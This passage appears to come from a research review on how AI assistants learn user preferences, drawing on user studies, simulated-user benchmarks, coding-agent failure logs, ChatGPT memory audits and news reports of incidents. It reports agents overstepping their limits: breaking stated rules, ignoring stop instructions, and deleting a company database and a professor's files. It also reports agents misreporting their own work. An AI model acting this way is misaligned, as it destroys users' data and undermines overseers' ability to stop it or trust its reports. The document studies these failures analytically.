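| With a description, and doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 55% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell correct pieces from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding doubt where it was warranted helped about as much as letting them see the board, even though the doubt appeared on only about half of the wrong pieces.

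The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to express that doubt, which a real assistant can't do. When they used the model's own estimate of its uncertainty instead, people noticed the doubt just as readily, but it often misled them. About 69% of these warnings were on pieces that were wrong. Since about 64% of all the pieces were wrong, random warnings would have been nearly as accurate.

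The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors because it responded to only one kind of difficulty. Vaguer instructions increased both the model's errors and its uncertainty. Adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed its uncertainty. The model often chose a look-alike and was almost as confident in it as in the right piece. Similarly, if the manager's report contains two tables of regional sales, an assistant may pick one without asking which the manager meant. The off-switch result explains why such misplaced confidence is dangerous.

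Newer models had the same weakness when Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions to them. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%, and their uncertainty predicted their errors only weakly.

Participants noticed when the model expressed doubt, and their ratings of its confidence fell from about 86 out of 100 to below 60. The experiment did not test whether they could resolve the doubt, because the recorded exchange did not continue after their answer. Participants could say that they would give a more specific instruction, but they never found out whether it would work.

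### Choices the assistant has shaped

The participants who saw the original messages accepted right and wrong pieces at nearly the same rate, so an assistant that learns from acceptance would have learned almost nothing from them. A choice is evidence of a preference only if the person would have been less likely to make it if they had preferred something else.

An assistant's wording can also change a person's choice without changing what they want. When the model expressed doubt about a correct piece because it was uncertain, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% for the same piece and instruction without the doubt. This comparison covers only 13 turns, and the researchers report it as a description, not as a tested result. An assistant that learned from those refusals would wrongly learn that people did not want the pieces they had asked for.

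Recommendations cause the same difficulty. Suppose the manager's assistant offers her a formal summary and a plain one, and recommends the formal one. Because she is busy and trusts the assistant, she accepts the recommendation 90% of the time if she prefers formal writing and 80% of the time if she prefers plain writing. Her choice of the formal summary should therefore multiply the odds that she prefers formal writing by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. An assistant that ignores its own influence might treat the choice like her first deletion of a table and multiply the odds by 7.39. Starting from even odds, it would be 98% sure after two such choices that she prefers formal writing, when the correct figure is 56%. It would then recommend formal summaries more often and collect more of the same misleading evidence.

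Her choice is more informative if she rejects the recommendation. She rejects it 10% of the time if she prefers formal writing and 20% of the time if she prefers plain writing, so one rejection doubles the odds that she prefers plain. An assistant could therefore record both its recommendation and her choice, and sometimes offer both versions without recommending either.

Watching people can change how they behave, even if the assistant recommends nothing. In the Tempo study, one participant worked harder than usual because the program was running, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. The strivings inferred from that week may partly describe who they wanted to appear to be. It is hard to say how serious this error is, because the person someone wants to be may reflect their values better than their habits do. A few participants became less aware of being watched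 as the week went on.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Experiments with people are slow and small, so most tests of assistants will probably continue to use simulated users. Researchers can check these simulated users against recordings of real programmers working with coding agents. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks for new agents. Its simulator has a record of what the original user asked for and when. After each turn by the new agent, it either sends a message or stays silent.

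Four people compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and tried to identify the real user. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close enough to half that they could not reliably tell the two apart.

A simulated user can sound human without doing what the particular person would have done. Wu and colleagues report that, with most agents, their simulated user conveyed between 72% and 74% of the original user's requests. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran a stricter test in *SWE-WhatIf*, using 89 recorded sessions. They gave several simulators the conversation before each of the real user's replies, and a language model rated how closely the simulated reply matched the real one in content and style.

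They also replayed every session with two agents. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. The second should do better if the simulated user reacts as the real one did. The score for each replay was

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

counting only messages after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed seven messages, where the real user had sent three, would score 80 × 4 / 8, or 40.

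| Simulated user | Similarity, one reply (0–100) | Similarity, three replies in a row | Wins for the agent that avoided the objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the user's goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| Terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

SWE-WhatIf models each thing the user wanted, what would satisfy it, and what led the user to ask for it. It was the only one of the four designs that favoured the more considerate agent significantly more often than chance. Even the best similarity scores are about half of the maximum of 100, but a perfect score is unrealistic because a person who answered twice would not write the same thing both times.

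People could not reliably distinguish sessions with SWE-Together's simulated user from real ones. Yet in 96% of its replays, the simulator let the agent continue at some point where the real user had stepped in. Seeming human is therefore poor evidence that a simulated user will object when a person would.

The simulator that was simply prompted with the user's goals resembles those in many other tests, although some of those more strictly limit what the simulated user may reveal. In 77.5% of its replays, it asked for something earlier than the real user had, so tests with such a simulator probably make it too easy for an assistant to learn what someone wants. SWE-WhatIf was also flawed. In 52% of its replays, it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

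The way a simulated user gives instructions can also change which assistant ranks first. Kim and colleagues compared five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the work, but fourth on the 23 tasks where at least one did. These groups are small, so the exact order may not hold, but a test that uses only one style of user could easily rank the wrong model first.

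Kim and colleagues also asked 16 users of coding agents to read replays of their own sessions in which a simulated version of them took their place. The participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as not like them. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said that the simulation kept insisting on a point that they would have let go. As in the Tempo study, people may be generous when they judge simulations of themselves. They also judged replies to situations they had never been in, so they could only say whether a reply seemed plausible, not whether they would have given it.

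Participants' comments on the agents show why the difference matters for proactive assistance. One participant liked an agent because it "listened to what I had to say", and was less happy with another that kept making its own suggestions. A simulated user built from old recordings can miss this irritation. The one in SWE-WhatIf, for example, does not react when the recording contains no relevant evidence. It also assumes that the user accepted every result they did not object to, even though silence is the weakest signal.

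Both simulators communicate only through messages and cannot edit the work directly, so they cannot test whether an assistant learns from such edits. A real programmer can open a file and rewrite a line, just as the manager can change "utilise" to "use" without telling her assistant.

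## Logs and incident reports from deployed assistants

Logs of real use show what people told an assistant while doing their own work. Coding agents are a useful source of these logs because many programmers publish their projects, and some also publish their conversations with the agent. Programmers can often run the code and find out within minutes whether the agent did what they wanted, whereas a manager may not learn that her report is hard to follow until the board reads it. But a log rarely records what the user wanted, so researchers have to infer it, mostly from the user's objections.

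### Finding misreadings in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had exported 14,789 of the sessions with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied the recordings for SWE-Together. In about 12,200 sessions, the developer used an agent inside a code editor, usually working alongside it. In the rest, the developer typed requests at a command line and tended to hand over larger tasks.

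The researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 read each session in full and pick out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It needed the whole session because an objection in the eighth message may only make sense alongside an instruction in the third. It had to quote the relevant messages for every episode.

This first pass produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. The model sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer had never minded. It also marked work as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the visible log. A second pass removed candidates that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

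Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and rated the extraction's completeness at an average of 1.77 out of 2. When the researchers repeated the process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. The count therefore seems fairly reliable, but it covers only misreadings that a developer objected to.

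GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, why, how much damage it did, and who fixed it. Its labels matched the experts' agreed answers 84% of the time for what went wrong, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts themselves chose the same cause in only 65% of cases, so the figures about causes are rough.

### Vague requests and broken rules

The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

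| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
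| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

When agents misread intent, they had usually made a plausible but wrong guess. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of images could be paginated. The agent made the page load more images as the user scrolled, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44.10% of the episodes where an agent misread intent, the developer's request had left out something important, as it did here.

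Other misreadings came from requests that were clearly worded but open to a second interpretation. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The mistake was understandable because people often complain by asking such questions, but the agent could have answered the question first with almost no downside.

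Agents broke stated rules more often than they misread intent. Some kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Another turned a small database change, which only had to allow empty values in one column, into a much larger piece of work. In these cases, neither a clarifying question nor a better guess about the developer's wishes would have helped, because the agent already had them in writing. Similarly, in the simulated memory tests, an assistant with the user's exact preferences still needed 1.6 corrections per session.

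The logs contain little evidence of why agents break rules. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these episodes to a failure to follow instructions, but they use this label when the agent clearly received the instruction and no more specific explanation fits. In another 4.91%, the agent seems to have followed its usual habits instead of the developer's rule. For instance, one agent was asked for a minimal script but added checks on data that the developer had already validated.

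Clarifying questions could have prevented only about one episode in seven, because an incomplete or ambiguous instruction was a cause in 15.36% of all episodes. The true share may be higher, since GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause in 26.85% of episodes, and developers may never notice some of the gaps in instructions that an agent fills wrongly.

### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program that had worked. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation.

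Severity was the least reliable label, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general pattern. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 often differed on whether an episode had caused reversible damage or only wasted effort. Lasting damage was rare in both models' labels, at under 2%.

The logs show a failure being fixed in only 9.33% of episodes, probably because developers report problems more readily than they confirm fixes. The agent made 91.49% of these fixes after the developer objected and 2.99% by correcting itself, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%.

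Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. That seems right, but the 91.49% figure is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The study counts a failure only if the developer objected, so the data would usually leave out mistakes that an agent caught itself before anyone complained. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

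### Whether a correction lasts

The probability that a session contained a failure was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 if it did not.

Agents may fail to carry corrections from one session to the next. In one session, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows command line did not accept. Without a note about this, an agent could easily make the same mistake in the next session. Faulty commands were the failure most likely to recur. When two sessions in a row both contained failures, a faulty command in the second was about four times as likely as usual if there had been one in the first.

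However, the same pattern would appear if some projects were harder than others or some developers complained more. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to fail, and a developer who has one long session may well have another. A better test would follow a single correction and check whether the agent broke the same rule again. That would be closer to what matters to the manager who has to tell her assistant a second time to leave the tables alone.

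### Why the falling share of misread intent is misleading

Between February 2025 and April 2026, misread intent made up a shrinking share of all failures. But when Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose slightly in both, by too little to rule out chance. The overall decline therefore doesn't show that agents were getting better at understanding people faster than they were improving in other ways.

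The overall fall in misread intent could have come from developers moving from editors, where it accounts for 28.39% of failures, to the command line, where it accounts for 24.31%. If command-line sessions went from 10% of all failures to 60%, and the rate for each kind of tool stayed the same, the overall share of misread intent would fall from 28.0% to 25.9% without any agent getting better at reading intent.

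The share of failures that are misreadings also doesn't show how often agents misread people. Tang and colleagues found that failures of all kinds became less frequent per user message, so agents may well misread people less often than they did. The decline might also come partly from the change of tools, because command-line sessions had 0.051 failures per user message and editor sessions had 0.132. The published comparison by tool covers only shares, so it doesn't show whether the change of tools contributed.

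The rise in broken rules is better established, because their share of failures grew significantly in both kinds of tool. The share of misreported work also rose overall, but the increase was not significant in either kind of tool, so it could have the same explanation as the fall in misread intent.

### Corrections that leave no message

When an agent gets something wrong, developers may edit the file themselves, reject the change with a click, or give up on the session, all without leaving a message for the researchers to find. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, but quietly repair small coding errors. The percentages for each kind of failure therefore depend partly on how likely developers are to complain about it.

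The study could have missed many cases of misread intent. It kept about 4,300 such episodes, but the second pass rejected about 2,700 other candidates because the developer had not corrected the supposed misreading. Many of those were probably false, since the model tended to apply its own standards, but some may have been real misreadings that the developer let pass.

SWE-chat offers a partial view of these silent corrections because it links each session to the code that the developer later saved. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe the version of September 2026, which contains almost 18,000 sessions. In the sessions where they could match code to the agent's work, 59.4% of all the code that agents wrote ended up in a *commit*, a saved version of the project. The agents had rewritten 8.1% themselves, and developers had deleted 29.8% before saving. (A separate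 figure of 65.4% leaves out the code that agents rewrote, so it measures how much of their finished work developers kept.)

The researchers checked 100 of those deletions, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most were more than small rearrangements. But as in the manager's report, a deletion alone doesn't show why the code was removed. The code may have been wrong, or it may have been an experiment that had served its purpose.

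Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where they left nearly all the writing to it, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the committed code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have met the developers' needs better when it wrote nearly everything, or the developers may have checked its work less carefully. In the second case, an assistant that treated all kept code as approved would draw the wrong conclusion about what the developers wanted.

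If a developer discards everything an agent produced, the session may never enter the dataset. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing because developers abandoned them, and those sessions deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

### How often users push back

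In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Most models also asked at low rates in the benchmarks that measure clarifying questions.

Baumann and colleagues found pushback in almost half of all turns, while Tang and colleagues found only about one failure for every 20 user messages at the command line. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. Tang and colleagues combined related objections into one episode and discarded weakly supported ones. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately, and their definition of pushback includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Their labels are also less certain, because a small model assigned them, and its labels for whether a message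 was pushback matched those of human experts only 79% of the time.

The figure doesn't mean that agents misread their users half the time. Most sessions with this much pushback still went reasonably well, since 87.5% of all sessions received a success rating of at least 50. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker," who kept the same goal throughout and corrected how the agent carried it out. Users who changed the goal itself accounted for only 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions.

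For these users, it may often be sensible for the agent to guess and accept corrections. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 20 seconds, and a developer can usually undo a bad edit. The act-or-ask rule favours going ahead in such cases, but skipping a question saves the user nothing if they then have to correct the agent.

It may be better to find misunderstandings before an agent starts work. Claude Code can first write a plan and then ask to leave its planning mode and begin. That request made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users apparently read the plan, saw that it wasn't what they wanted, and stopped the agent before it changed anything. Their situation is close to the one in the off-switch game where the robot announces its plan and waits.

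The September figures differ from those of the first release in April, some of which Tang and colleagues quote.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions that used Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | 4.5% |
| Turns followed by pushback | 41% | 45.7% |
| Agent-written code that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |

The newer version has more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so comparing the two versions doesn't show whether agents' code became much more useful in five months or their users became harder to please. Within the newer data, pushback stayed fairly steady from January to September, so the higher pushback figure probably reflects which sessions the researchers included or how they labelled them.

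The growing share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything explains at most part of the increase in surviving code. Developers keep more of the code from these sessions, but even a complete switch to them would raise the average by only about 9 points, and it rose by 15. Better models may explain some of the rest, but so may the roughly 500 new repositories. About 16% of the sessions still come from the repository of Entire.io, the tool that collects the data.

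### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Coding logs show how people react to an assistant's work, but not what the assistant has concluded about those people. Two groups studied these conclusions directly by asking ChatGPT users to donate their chat archives, which record each time ChatGPT saved a note to its memory.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from the archives of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 notes from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

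Users had asked for only 4% of the notes in the first study and 4.64% in the second, and ChatGPT had started the rest. Both groups identified requests by searching the preceding message for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the result. Zaman and Hoque argue that this contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. Dash and colleagues point out that the company's documentation also allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request. People may welcome many of these notes, since somebody who mentions a nut allergy while asking for a recipe would probably be glad not to repeat it. But they may not know the note exists. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, ChatGPT did not always display a notice that it had saved something.

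Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are "directly grounded" in what the user wrote, but they measured this by how many of a note's words also appear in the user's messages and earlier notes. The figure was 47% when they compared each note only with the message that triggered it. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer text contains more words that could match. Nor does the measure show that the notes are accurate, since a note could repeat a user's words exactly and still get the meaning wrong.

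A second measure, which comes closer to accuracy, is whether each note followed from what the user had written. GPT-4o rated the notes, and Dash and colleagues checked a sample of its ratings by hand. It rated 77% of the notes as stated by the user directly or in other words, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

Some of the poorly rated notes may be true. GPT-4o rated "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported because the user had only asked for similar bands, but most people who ask for bands like Nirvana like Nirvana. It marked one user's name as unsupported because it did not have the uploaded file that the name probably came from. ChatGPT also recorded that someone's occupation had "changed" to creative director after the user asked it for a more interesting job than travel writer. That person was probably a character in a story, so the note may have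 accurately reflected the conversation without saying anything useful about the user.

Neither group asked the users whether the notes were right, so the audits test only whether somebody said something like what the note contains. They don't test whether it was true, is still true, or matters. If the manager's assistant turned "two pages at most" into "prefers two-page reports", an automated judge might well accept the note as a paraphrase.

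Zaman and Hoque worry about this kind of mistake in notes about health. One of their examples records that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough" (they replaced identifying details with invented ones). A cough may last two weeks, but the note remains until somebody removes it. They conclude that ChatGPT selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, but their counts don't support the word "selectively". Symptoms were the main subject of 16.02% of the conversations containing health information, but only 4.31% of the notes containing it. ChatGPT seems to have been less likely to save symptoms than other health details, although the symptoms it did save could still lead to mistakes later.

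The audits also raise a privacy problem. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the notes, and Zaman and Hoque found health-related information in 41%, most of it background such as age or occupation.

Both groups studied individual notes that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, not the profile that its newer "dreaming" process compiles. Outside researchers may find that profile harder to audit because users can't see all of it.

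### Four accidents

Misreading the user's intent is only one possible cause of the rare, seriously damaging failures that news reports cover, although the reports often present them as misunderstandings. An agent may also lose an earlier instruction, for instance because its software shortened a long conversation to fit what the model can read. It may understand the task but do something the person never asked for, or choose the right action and carry it out badly. These causes need different remedies, and a clarifying question helps mainly with misread intent.

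Faulty execution was the most likely cause of an incident in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked a Claude Code agent to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the original files alone. The agent made a test folder containing 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere. When the agent cleared out the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions to the developer's working files. It removed 48,218 of them in under two minutes and destroyed the stored history that could have restored them.

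The agent seems to have understood the goal and the limit, because it worked in a separate folder as instructed. It failed to see that deleting one set of files would delete the other. This account is based on a Reddit post that is no longer online, and TechRadar mentions no independent check of the logs.

An accident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, looks more like overreach. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's database in nine seconds while working on a routine task, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jer Crane, quotes the agent as saying it acted on its own to fix a mismatch in login credentials. If so, it was working toward the right goal by a disastrous method. It also reportedly broke a rule against taking destructive actions without permission.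 The details of what the agent did come from Crane, who recovered the data two days later.

In February, Summer Yue, who researches AI safety at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox after it had worked as she intended on a small test inbox. TechRadar reports that it deleted or archived hundreds of emails and carried on after she told it to stop. A larger inbox gives an agent more to read, which may have caused OpenClaw to lose an early instruction, but the published facts are too thin to establish this. TechRadar doesn't give her original instruction or any cause, and a lost early instruction would not explain why the agent ignored a new one. In the coding logs, Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of failures to earlier context that the agent had not carried forward.

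In November, Claude deleted files belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the cause is unknown. Baude had asked it to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reproduces the message he found when he returned, in which Claude said it had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes "by accident". It had found one wrong page number but had not yet edited the notes. A report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo adds that Baude had not asked Claude to reorganise his files, and did not specify which version of Claude he was using.

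It seems unlikely that the agent misread Baude's intent, because a request for new page numbers is hard to mistake for a request to delete a syllabus. The agent may have made an error while carrying out the request, or it may have gone beyond what he asked. Baude published a screenshot of the agent's message, which is better evidence than a description alone, but his request and the recovery of the files are known only from his own account.

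In three of the four stories the agent apologizes or explains itself, but a language model can produce a convincing account of its own mistake without having any record of what caused it. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the failures that Tang and colleagues found. The explanation Baude's agent gave, "through my own carelessness", is therefore very weak evidence of why the files disappeared.

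Four cases can't show how often such accidents happen. An agent that builds the wrong kind of page navigation wastes ten minutes and never makes the news, while one that deletes a syllabus can attract two million views. This difference in publicity probably explains why misread intent is common in the logs but hard to find among the publicized accidents.

Backups would have helped more than a better understanding of the user. Baude restored everything from earlier versions that Dropbox had kept, so his accident did little lasting harm. The developer in the September case apparently had no copy elsewhere. Approval rules like those for OpenAI's dots might have stopped the agent at PocketOS, because Crane would presumably have refused to let it delete the database. They might not have saved the 48,218 files, because the developer would probably have agreed if the agent had asked to clear out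 its test folder.
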